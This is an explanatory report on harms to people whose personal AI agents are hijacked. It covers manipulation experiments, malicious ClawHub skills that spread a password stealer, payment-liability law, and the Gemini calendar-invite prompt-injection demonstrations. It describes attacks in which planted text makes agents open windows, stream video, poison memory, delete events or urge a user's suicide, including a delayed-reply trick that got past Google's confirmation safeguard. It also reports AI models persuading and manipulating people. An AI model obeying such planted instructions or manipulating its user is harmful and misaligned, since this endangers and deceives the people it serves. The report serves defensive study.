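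Sabour's participants made imaginary choices with imaginary money. A separate and much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), used money that participants believed was theirs. It included nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side, with either instructions to use manipulative tactics or only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards. Participants could then act on their opinion by giving up or investing part of a bonus.

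In finance, both versions of the model changed more people's minds and got more people to invest their bonus than the cards did. The effect was weaker for public policy and weakest for health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results from India also differed from the British and American ones in most comparisons. Because the effect depends so much on the subject and the audience, Sabour's 61.4% shouldn't be treated as a general rate at which AI can mislead people.

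### From manipulative chatbots to a hijacked agent

In all these experiments, the researchers set up the chatbot and controlled its instructions throughout. An attacker who plants text in one email usually has less control, because the text has to compete with the instructions of the agent's maker and may affect only one answer. The results therefore apply better to an attacker who has taken over the whole agent, or planted a lasting note in its memory, than to an attack like the one on bunq's assistant.

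The study by Li and colleagues most closely matches the situation of a hijacked agent's user. Its 303 participants each did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip, with a compromised agent. Among those who had seen only a general notice, just 8.6% said afterwards that they had noticed something unusual or were unsure. Only 2.7% correctly described the attack. Before the tasks, 75% of all participants were confident that they could spot problems with AI. Participants rated a task involving a medical report as the most serious, but only 7.3% noticed the tampering.

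A warning that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious raised the share of people who noticed the attack to 25%. It is uncertain how much better this works than the notice, because Li and colleagues report the three warning groups as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Many people who saw one of the stronger warnings but missed the attack said they trusted the system more afterwards, apparently because they took the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after their safety.

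Real users may be easier to deceive than these participants, because they may have relied on their agent for months, while the participants had used theirs for a few minutes. In Li's tasks, 23% of people who doubted the agent's answers noticed the attack, compared with 7% of the rest. This doesn't prove that trust makes people miss attacks, because noticing something odd would also make them doubt the answers. Still, months of correct answers are unlikely to make users more watchful.

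A hijacked agent also needs to persuade its user less. Sabour's manipulative agent had to talk people out of a good option they could see on screen. A personal agent that does the shopping can leave the good option off its list. Zhan's chatbots had to ask people for facts that a personal agent may already have in its notes.

On the other hand, real users know their own lives. Li's participants were working with invented mailboxes and CVs, so they had no reason to find a wrong detail strange. Someone who had just come back from a trip booked with Northstar Travel might well ask who Harbor Clearing was. Real users also have their own money at stake, and they have more chances to notice a deception that lasts three days than one that lasts 40 minutes. Most users still seem likely to miss a well-made deception the first time they see it. These experiments were too short to show how long it would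 take them to find out.

### Manipulation without a loss

Suppose an attacker plants a note in a man's agent to make it recommend a hotel that is paying the attacker. The man books a room at a fair price and enjoys his stay. He can't point to anything he has lost, and it is not obvious that anyone has harmed him.

Akbulut and colleagues would say that the man was harmed. They distinguish process harm, which lies in how manipulation gets around a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs when the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interests. Rational persuasion offers reasons that people can examine and reject, whereas manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens their ability to do so. On this view, that is always a harm, even if it is small or outweighed. The man wanted to choose his own hotel, and someone else chose it for him without his knowledge.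 Citron and Solove also list manipulation as an autonomy harm.

The EU's AI Act sets a higher bar. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, Article 5 prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The hotel guest's case would almost certainly not meet that threshold. A threshold makes sense in a law that prohibits products, but manipulation that falls below it may still be harmful.

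A more basic objection is that nobody can measure process harm or reliably tell it apart from ordinary persuasion, such as a hotel's advertising or a friend's exaggeration. The DeepMind experiments give this objection some support. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as false promises, appeals to fear and made-up urgency. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind. Counting cues is therefore a poor measure of a model's influence. Counting changed minds does not show manipulation, because an honest argument may have changed them. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues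 call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy".

The objection is strong when the question is whether a chatbot argued fairly, but much weaker when someone has hijacked an agent, because then it matters more who chose the answer and whether the user knew. The man asked his own agent for a good hotel and unknowingly got a paid recommendation. The planted note in the agent's memory, if it survives, is evidence of that, and nobody has to measure what went on in his mind. The same recommendation in an advertisement would be ordinary persuasion, because he would know it came from the hotel. Similarly, a client whose financial adviser took a secret commission has a complaint even if the investment did well.

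It is better to record this case as a harm to the man's autonomy and to state that he lost no money. He will go on relying on the agent, and its next recommendation may be for a doctor or a loan. A record that lists only financial losses would not show until then that he had been affected. Some would call this a wrong rather than a harm, since his life is no worse than it would have been. That distinction is reasonable, and it is a good reason to rank his case as less serious than an emptied bank account.

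By this argument, an agent maker that secretly ranks its paying partners first puts its users in the same position as the hotel guest, even though no outsider has attacked anything.

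## Stolen money: malicious OpenClaw skills and payments made by an agent

In early 2026, criminals uploaded malicious add-ons to ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, to steal things they could turn into money. Koi Security, a security company, began checking the marketplace in late January and published its findings on 1 February. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company examined 2,857 skills and judged 341 of them malicious. Of these, 335 directed users to Atomic Stealer, a program that copies valuable data from Macs. Someone who wanted summaries of videos might install a skill called "youtube-summarize-pro", be told that it needed another program first, and install that program, which was the stealer.

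### What the skills took

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers needed only one instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill on ClawHub, which did not tie the account to a verified identity. They gave their skills names like those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. A cautious user who picked the skill with the best ratings may therefore have picked a malicious one.

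The stealers ran on Macs and Windows computers. They took passwords saved in the browser, cryptocurrency wallet data, keys for paid language models, and SSH keys, which can be used to log in to other computers. Such programs usually also copy session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, so a thief may not need the password. The wallet data is the quickest to turn into money. Anyone with a wallet's secret key can send the coins away, and no bank can reverse the transfer.

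Most of these thefts did not depend on controlling the agent. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86%) presented a harmless-looking task that supposedly required the user or the agent to install another program first. Criminals have long planted malware in other software marketplaces in much the same way. If the agent installed the program, it was following a stranger's instructions, so the attacker had taken over that one task. When users installed it themselves, the agent served mainly to lure them. The thief gets the same passwords either way, and still has them after the skill is deleted.

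A few skills targeted the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* describes two that rewrote the agent's identity and purpose. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that an installed skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to, so it could spend the user's money without stealing a password.

### How many skills, and how many victims

Other security companies confirmed the campaign, but estimates of its size varied by company and date. The Chinese company Antiy extended Koi's work and, by 5 February, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The count had been 341 four days earlier, and the increase probably owes at least as much to a wider search as to new uploads. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, compared with 12% in Koi's audit. Trend Micro separately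 confirmed that skills on ClawHub were spreading Atomic Stealer.

None of these figures measures how many people were harmed. A malicious skill might harm thousands of people or, if nobody installs it, none. Download numbers would normally help, but the attackers had inflated them. Victims might also never connect an emptied wallet with a skill for summarising videos. The counts are strong evidence that criminals tried to rob OpenClaw users on a large scale, but by themselves they don't establish that any user lost money, or how much.

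ClawHub has since grown too large for anyone to check by hand. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of listed skills nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of the year. Since 78% of skills had no stars or comments, users had little feedback from others to judge them by. Three automatic security scanners disagreed about 38% of the skills they had all checked (23,702 of 61,990). A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak reassurance, though the disagreement doesn't mean that these skills are all dangerous. A victim who blames a skill may also find that one scanner flags it and another doesn't.

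### Jason Weitzman's $315

In June 2026 Jason Weitzman, a Californian who used Claude to help build software for his company, reported losing money and blamed a skill (ABC7 San Francisco, *Martinez man says his AI was hacked*, 2026). His bank, Chase, alerted him to several gift purchases in euros that he had not authorised. Two of them, worth about $315, went through, and his statements showed more charges over the next two days. The purchases were apparently from Anthropic, since Chase later cited a Claude receipt and Anthropic gave the refund.

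Weitzman, a former information security director, looked for the cause himself. He says he found a skill with instructions for Claude to buy gift accounts using the digital wallet on his computer. Anthropic replied that the charges appeared to come from "a compromise of the user's device, not the Claude app itself".

Both of them could be right. A malicious skill on Weitzman's computer would be a compromise of his device, and Claude could have followed the skill's instructions without any fault in the app's code. But malware could also have used his saved payment details or a logged-in browser without involving Claude. That would have been an ordinary theft in which the stolen money was spent on Claude gifts. Nothing suggests that his skill came from ClawHub, which serves a different agent.

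Chase's evidence does little to show who or what placed the order. The bank rejected Weitzman's claim partly because of the receipt, which, as he pointed out, shows only that a transaction took place. It also noted that the order came from his usual IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. That makes a thief at a distant computer less likely, though thieves sometimes route their traffic through a victim's machine. The address can't distinguish Weitzman from an agent or malware running on his computer, because all three would use the same one.

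Better evidence would be the text of the skill, a record of what Claude did that day, and Anthropic's log of the session that placed the order. ABC7 San Francisco does not report that anyone independent examined these. Chase says it asked Weitzman for evidence of hacking and he declined to provide more, but he says it never asked. A careful record would therefore list a loss of about $315, later refunded, and say that Weitzman attributes it to a takeover of his agent. Few other users will be able to prove more than Weitzman, who is a former security director.

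### When a US bank has to bear the loss

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its rules, Regulation E, cover most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A customer who reports a lost card or stolen login within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. After that the limit is $500, but a customer who doesn't report the theft within 60 days of it appearing on a statement can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days. The bank can't use a customer's carelessness as a reason to raise these limits.

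The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) treats person-to-person payments as unauthorised if a thief made them with a login stolen in a data breach or obtained by deceiving the customer. Someone who loses a bank password to Atomic Stealer should therefore have a good claim.

If the customer has given an agent their login, however, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorised, even if they go beyond what the customer intended, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The customer stays responsible unless they have told the bank they have withdrawn permission, or the bank has breached its own security procedures. Goodwin considers this largely settled for both human and AI agents.

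That reading suits an agent that makes a mistake better than one that a criminal controls. Suppose a man gives his daughter his bank card to buy groceries. If she buys a phone instead, he bears the loss, because he trusted her with the card. If a thief takes the card out of her bag, the payments are unauthorised. Copying an agent's access token is much like stealing the card. Prompt injection is more like a stranger phoning the daughter, pretending to be her father and telling her to pay for something with the card. The bank would argue that the father gave her the card, and he would reply that he never authorised the stranger to use it.

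It is also unclear whether Regulation E's exception applies to software, because it covers a "person" to whom the customer gave access, and a program is not a person. If the agent is only a tool, a court might decide that whoever controlled it made the payment. The customer would then have a much stronger claim after a takeover, but a weaker one after an honest mistake by the agent, because the customer was the one controlling it.

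Lawyers and bankers differ on what this means for banks' liability. Lande (2026), writing on a law firm's banking blog, warned that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. CBA, the trade group for American consumer banks, concluded after a symposium that the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. For payments by a hijacked agent, that seems more accurate than "largely settled".

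Regulation Z, a separate set of rules for credit cards, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a payment also counts as authorised if the person making it had apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable to think that person was allowed to pay. A shop that had received ten genuine orders from the same agent could argue that it had no reason to doubt the eleventh.

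### The same payment under EU law

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer agreed to it in the way arranged with the bank. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their login details. A record that the login or card was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed, so an argument like Chase's, based on a receipt and an IP address, might fail.

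The directive doesn't specify what a user has agreed to by telling an agent to "pay the bills". Maria's €900 payment could be authorised or unauthorised, depending on how it was made. If the attacker had the agent pay with a saved login while she was asleep, she never agreed to that payment, and the bank's best argument would be that sharing the login was grossly negligent. If the agent told her the money was for a genuine bill and she approved the transfer on her phone, the bank would call it authorised, even though the agent had deceived her about who would receive it.

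Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account number. A warning about a mismatch would probably have stopped Maria. The warning might not have helped if the agent was filling in the form, because the attacker's agent, not Maria, would have read it.

The table gives the likely result in four situations, assuming that the user reports the loss promptly.

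| How the payment happened | US bank account | EU bank account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the bank password and pays without the agent | Unauthorised | Unauthorised, though gross negligence can cost the user the refund |
| The agent misunderstands the user and pays too much | Authorised, on Goodwin's reading | Depends on what the user agreed to |
| An attacker controls the agent, which pays with a login the user gave it | Disputed | Disputed |
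| A hijacked agent deceives the user, who makes the payment personally | Normally authorised | Normally authorised |

### What the banks did

By mid-October 2026, the American banks JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Bank of America had all moved to restrict outside agents without waiting for the law to become clearer (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citi barred the agents from logging in or making transactions, but still let some approved services read account data. Bank of America said its limits would stay until it had worked out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises. It also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account.

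Customers were already ignoring such rules. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, citing Axios, reported in October that major banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts, and that in many cases the customers had given the agent their password.

In November several banks changed the terms their customers agree to. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Citi now holds customers responsible for whatever an outside AI tool does with their account, even if hackers have broken into the tool. Customers who use Citi's own agents don't take on this extra liability. PNC and Citizens issued similar terms or warnings.

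PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. That is a real problem, but banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent can move idle money to an account that pays interest. Albu reports an estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. Citi's exemption for its own agents is easier to defend if Citi has tested them and can see their instructions, but the exemption also favours Citi's products.

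The new terms may matter less in court than they appear to, because customers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a payment by a hijacked agent is legally unauthorised, Citi can't make the customer bear the loss through its user agreement, and if the payment is authorised, Citi hardly needs the clause. The terms could still prevent some losses by discouraging people from linking an agent to their account. They could also discourage victims with good claims from making them, if those victims believe that an invalid clause applies.

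Regulators have sent mixed signals. According to Albu, they privately welcomed the October restrictions, and officials think the law may need clarifying. Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting financial regulator, had said in June that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026). In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who use agents (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

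The card networks have concentrated on giving agents their own payment credentials. In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both replace the card number with a substitute, much as OpenAI's Wallet does, which lets a bank recognise an agent's purchase and makes it easier to enforce a spending limit. The substitute would also help show what the user had allowed, the evidence missing from Weitzman's dispute, but it would not stop an attacker from spending within the limit.

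### Losses that follow the payment

Weitzman's direct loss was about $315, which he got back, but the money was only part of the harm. He contacted Anthropic perhaps two dozen times. Anthropic banned his account, which locked him out of customer support and the tool he was using to build his company's software. His appeal failed, and so did his claim with Chase. Anthropic refunded him and restored his access after a television station intervened, which most people can't count on.

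Some of these later losses are economic, such as any work his company couldn't do during the ban. The hours and the frustration count as psychological harm on Citron and Solove's list, and surveys of identity theft victims link slow recoveries with severe distress. A bank that suspects fraud may have good reason to freeze an account, but the customer's rent payment may then bounce and the landlord may charge a fee. After a small theft, losses like these can easily exceed the amount stolen. They also continue after a refund, so a record that lists only the net loss would show Weitzman's loss as zero.

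It is harder to say who bears the loss when the attacker deceives a contact. Maria's friend sent the €300 herself after reading a false message, so the friend's bank will probably treat the payment as authorised, even if Maria's bank refunds the €900 that the same attacker took. Maria neither wrote the message nor received the money, so she would not normally legally owe her friend anything. She may well repay her friend anyway, because the request came from her address and she wants to keep the friendship.

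If she does, her own loss rises by €300 and her friend's falls to nothing, but the attacker still took €1,200. A register that took a report from each of them could easily count the €300 twice. A refund of the €900 would likewise only move that loss to the bank. Registers would therefore do better to record the amount taken separately from each party's loss, and to date the losses, since they can change for months.

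## Physical danger and intrusion at home: the Gemini calendar experiment

A personal AI agent that controls a boiler, a camera or the windows can put its user in physical danger if an attacker takes it over. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes a demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat. Three researchers planted instructions in a calendar invitation, and Google's assistant Gemini followed them. It turned off the lights, rolled up the shutters over four windows at once and turned on the boiler, all without the residents' request. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

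### What the researchers made Gemini do

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios in five classes. The researchers planted instructions in the title of an invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document. When the user asked Gemini about the week's appointments, it read the planted instructions along with the real entries. In many of the tests, Gemini did not act on them until the user gave an ordinary reply, such as thanking it. This delay got round one of Google's safeguards, and it would also make it harder for a victim to connect an open shutter with a stranger's invitation.

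The classes differ in what the attacker gets Gemini to do:

- **Short-term context poisoning** changes what Gemini tells the user during one conversation. In one test it announced a false medical result and urged the user to commit suicide.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** carries the effect into later conversations, for example to spread disinformation.
- **Tool misuse** turns a tool against the user who called on it. Asked to read out the week's events, Gemini deleted one at random.
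- **Automatic agent invocation** uses text in the calendar to operate something unrelated to it. This is how the researchers controlled the windows, boiler and lights.
- **Automatic app invocation** starts other apps on an Android phone. Gemini opened a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and a web page that revealed the phone's rough location.

Nassi and colleagues refer to 14 demonstrations but describe new experiments for only 11 of the scenarios. They inferred that phishing was possible from a test in which Gemini recommended an investment, and cited someone else's earlier work for disinformation. They did not build the worm, an email that would steal a user's data and then send itself to the user's contacts. The email theft sent only the subject line of one message to the researchers' server.

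The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so the experiment shows that takeover was possible and had physical effects, but nobody was harmed. Andy Wen, who manages security products at Google, told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, nevertheless classes the experiment as an incident because the harm was "realized or at least demonstrated", which does not distinguish a test from an actual injury.

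Wen also objected that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had used emails or documents instead. In the paper, they assume that most people never change the setting, which would support Wen's objection if the default is strict. The objection matters less when the user knows the attacker, because the stricter setting still allows invitations from known senders.

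### How the risk assessment works

Nassi and colleagues adapted their assessment method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Organisations normally use this kind of assessment to protect their own assets, but here it is meant to protect a private individual who uses Gemini for email, meetings and home appliances.

The assessment first lists what the user could lose and who might want to attack them. The assets include the user's current location and state of mind as well as their data and devices. The possible attackers include a burglar, a marketer, an obsessive fan, and a boss or spouse who wants to know where the user is.

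The researchers then grade the impact of each scenario in four areas:

| Grade | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight effect on mental health | Loss of non-sensitive data, such as photos already on social media |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to reverse | Significant effect on mental health, or a negligible one on the home | Attacker learns the user's neighbourhood or town |
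| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes significant effort to reverse | Effect on the home that could lead to worse, such as a burglary | Loss of important information, such as appointments |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as control of an account | Possible danger to life | Loss of emails or passwords, or live video or audio of the user |

The overall impact is the highest of the four grades, which for the opened windows is critical. The researchers rated the financial impact as negligible and the operational impact as minor, since the user can close the windows again. They rated the safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the user at home.

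Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The windows attack scores as follows:

- Equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough.
- Expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree or similar skills.
- Opportunity: 3, because the attacker can try at any time.
- Knowledge: 2, because the attacker needs the user's email address.
- Preparation: 3, because it takes less than a day.
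- User involvement: 2, because the attack depends on something the user does often.

The average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood with impact. A very likely attack with a critical impact gets the highest risk rating, critical.

| Scenario | Initial risk | Risk with the researchers' proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
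| Opening the windows | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
| Spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech | High | Low |
| Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| Controlling the lights | High | Low |
| Locating the user | High | Low |
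| Spam | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Medium | Very low |
| Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, rate high or above. The paper gives the share as 73%, which doesn't match its own list.

The last column shows the risk under defences the researchers proposed themselves, not the risk after Google's fixes. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of powerful processors, doctorate-level knowledge of AI, details of how Google's safeguards work and several months. The six scores then average 7/6, or about 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". The cut-off is 1.2, so one extra point on any of the six would have raised the risk rating for the windows from medium to high.

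### Google's defences and the second attack

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five defences that the company introduced, including detecting planted instructions with dedicated programs, removing suspicious links, and asking the user to confirm certain risky actions. Google told the researchers that it had rerun their attacks, with many variations, and confirmed that the defences worked against them.

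Or Yair, one of the three researchers, soon got past the new defences. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published by SafeBreach, the security firm where he works, describes attacks on Gemini's voice assistant through notifications from messaging apps such as WhatsApp. His old method of delaying an action now failed every time, but a new one reproduced almost all the earlier outcomes, including opening windows, controlling the boiler, starting a video call and obtaining the user's location. Google's confirmation step did not prevent this, because a user who answered "yes" to a harmless question could unknowingly authorise a different action. The video call was the least realistic test, since Yair had set up the phone so that a trusted web address led to his own server.

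The second attack also let Yair do things that the first had not. He planted a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a task to read out the user's recent messages every evening. He could also make Gemini announce a false message as if it came from one of the user's real contacts, even without knowing the contact's name. People often use voice assistants while driving, when they can't easily check the screen. A false message that sent someone to a particular address could put them in physical danger, though Yair did not test that.

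Yair reported the flaws to Google in August 2025, the month the original experiment became widely known. Google confirmed in November that improved detection had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against real people.

The second attack suggests that the researchers overestimated the equipment and knowledge an attacker would need when they gave both low scores in their table. Yair found the gap in the safeguard by trial and error, and his account mentions no special hardware. If both scores return to their original values and the other assumptions stay the same, the average rises to 11/6, or about 1.83. That counts as "likely", and the risk from the opened windows becomes very high. This isn't a strict test of the prediction, because Google's defences differed from the proposed ones.

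Google has not claimed to have ended prompt injection. Google DeepMind (2025) said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive, and acknowledged that determined attackers might still find new weaknesses. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on AI security at Google, writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The company now simulates attacks on services such as Gmail and Docs, with and without each defence. Gavish reports that fewer attacks succeed but gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often attacks still succeed.

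The original experiment ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are several generations old, so its success is weak evidence that the attack would work on the current assistant. Meanwhile, Google has expanded Gemini's uses at home, and its *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home* suggests locking up the house with one spoken command on the way out. Yair tested the assistant on a phone, so his results don't show whether Gemini for Home has the same weaknesses. Other agents raise similar concerns. In his test of Meta's Muse, Patrick Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone.

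### What the ratings capture and what they miss

The method's main strength is that it assesses harm to the person. A count of stolen records would be zero for an opened window, a boiler left on or a deleted appointment. The four areas also keep a small financial loss from making a serious intrusion look trivial. Under the same assessment, Maria's copied emails would make the impact critical even if the attacker had taken no money.

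The likelihood score needs more caution because it measures only how easily an attacker could succeed, not how many people are trying. It is therefore not the chance that a Gemini user will suffer the attack. An attack rated "very likely" can still be "exceedingly rare", as Wen put it, if few criminals see any profit in opening a stranger's windows.

The impact grades are the researchers' judgements about what could follow, and the researchers traced the consequences further in some areas than in others. They gave the opening of the windows a severe safety grade because it could lead to a burglary, but a negligible financial grade, even though a burglar could also steal property. WIRED also describes shutters rolling up in the flat, whereas the paper refers to windows opening. If only the shutters opened, people could see in, but the glass might still keep them out. The case for a severe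 safety grade would then be weaker, though the overall rating would stay critical because of the privacy grade.

The safety scale caps psychological harm at moderate, so the message urging suicide gets the same safety grade as turning on the lights. For most users that message would be a nasty shock, but it could endanger the life of someone already in crisis, and the scale defines a danger to life as a critical impact.

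The rating for location has a similar problem. Nassi and colleagues treat a user's town as moderately private, below the titles of their meetings, which is reasonable for the typical user they had in mind. But for a woman who has moved to escape a violent former partner, the name of her town may be the most dangerous fact the agent holds. If the assessment graded her safety as critical, the risk from being located would rise from high to critical, even though the attack was the same. A general rating can't account for this, so anyone recording a real case would need to ask who the victim was and who learned the location.

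### People whom a partner stalks or abuses

Abusers already use connected devices in the home. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023), a study based on 20 interviews, examines how abusers use smart thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers to spy on and harass their partners. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that specialists at Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, also see abusers manipulating smart light bulbs and covertly using smart assistants. Pickering's *When technology hurts* draws on interviews with 15 physically disabled women whom Refuge had supported. One described cameras in every room, listening devices and smart technology throughout her home.

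Referrals to Refuge's specialist team rose from 512 in 2024 to 829 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns*. Today's Family Lawyer's *Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals* reports that 43% of referrals in the year to March 2026 involved economic abuse, which the team also handles. The figures therefore don't show how many people were abused through home devices, and part of the rise may come from more people knowing where to find help.

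None of this research describes an abuser hijacking a personal AI agent, and no such case appears to be on public record. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim might blame a faulty switch or her own memory. A simpler explanation is that abusers may not need to hijack the agent. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) points out that abusers often have access to shared devices and accounts, including their partner's phone. A man who can unlock his wife's phone can ask her assistant where she is going on Thursday, and so take over the agent for that task without exploiting any flaw in it.

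In some homes, an abuser will have set up the agent. If he tells it to turn off the heating while his partner is alone in the house, the agent is obeying its user and nobody has taken it over. His partner is a third party, so an assessment limited to harm to the user would leave out the harm to her.

Prompt injection would be most useful to an abuser who has lost that access, such as a former partner who has moved out. He probably still knows the victim's email address, and her calendar may still treat him as a known sender. Changing the locks and her passwords would not stop a malicious calendar invitation. If the lights went on and off at night, the records might show only that her assistant had given the command. She could have as much trouble proving that someone else was responsible as a user whose agent has sent messages in their name.

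Google's confirmation requests offer some protection against a former partner at a distance, but little against a partner who has the phone in his hand and can approve the request himself. In December 2026 Google announced optional "expert features", including intrusion logging, for Android users at risk of targeted attacks (Lee and Farafonova, 2026, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*). Such a log might help someone investigate a suspected break-in, but the features are not specific to Gemini. A woman whose partner checks her phone may also be unable to switch them on without him noticing.

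## How incident registers and researchers sort the harm by type

Two public registers of AI incidents list OpenClaw cases from early 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that language models help to write. A non-profit project runs the other, the AI Incident Database, with human editors. The registers use different definitions of when a danger becomes a harm, so an event may count as an incident in one but not in the other.

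### The OECD's incidents and hazards

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates harm that has occurred from harm that could occur. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. Use includes deliberate misuse, so an attack through an agent can be an incident even if the agent worked as designed.

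The definition lists four groups of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A takeover can cause losses in several of these groups. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, damage to a person's reputation under rights, and financial loss under property. They also count damage to a company's reputation as harm to property, so a false message could fall under rights if it discredits a plumber and under property if it discredits the plumber's firm. Privacy has no group of its own and has to be classed under rights.

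The group of harms to rights also makes incidents harder to tell from hazards, because it counts a breach of a legal duty as a harm. If a company illegally leaves its customers' messages open to the internet, that breach could make the event an incident even if nobody read them. A register that counts exposure as harm may therefore be applying the definition correctly, but it should identify the duty and who broke it. An OpenClaw owner who left their own control panel open may have broken no law.

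### The 2025 reporting form

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns the definitions into a form with 29 fields, chosen from 88 in four existing schemes. The seven mandatory fields are the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, who is reporting it, supporting material, severity and harm type. The table shows the fields most relevant to victims, filled in for Maria's fictional case.

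| Field | Options | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (mandatory) | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster, other | Incident |
| Harm type (mandatory) | Physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest, human or fundamental rights, other | Economic, psychological, rights, and perhaps reputational |
| Amount of harm | Economic losses, deaths, injuries, number of people affected, compensation, other | €1,200 lost, and an unknown number of correspondents affected |
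| Who was affected | Consumers, children, workers, trade unions, business, government, civil society, general public, other | Consumer for Maria, and probably "other" for her friend |
| Effect on rights | Short written answer | A stranger copied her medical letters |
| Unintended or wrongful use | Short written answer | An attacker controlled her agent for three days |

Users and other affected people can use the form to submit reports, so Maria's friend could file one too. This is an advantage over a register that takes reports only from companies and journalists.

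The form records whether harm occurred under severity, not separately for each harm type. Someone reporting Maria's case could tick "economic" and "reputational", but would have to use the description to explain that the money was gone while the damage to her reputation was uncertain. Giving the number of victims is optional. The form lists human autonomy among the principles the event may have affected, but not among the harm types, so the agent's false reassurance to Maria has no obvious place.

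The field on the AI system's role is more useful. It has separate options for a malfunction that directly caused the harm and for intentional misuse, and submitters can choose more than one. A submitter who filled it in properly could distinguish an agent that deleted files by mistake from one that deleted them for an attacker.

### How language models write the OECD's entries

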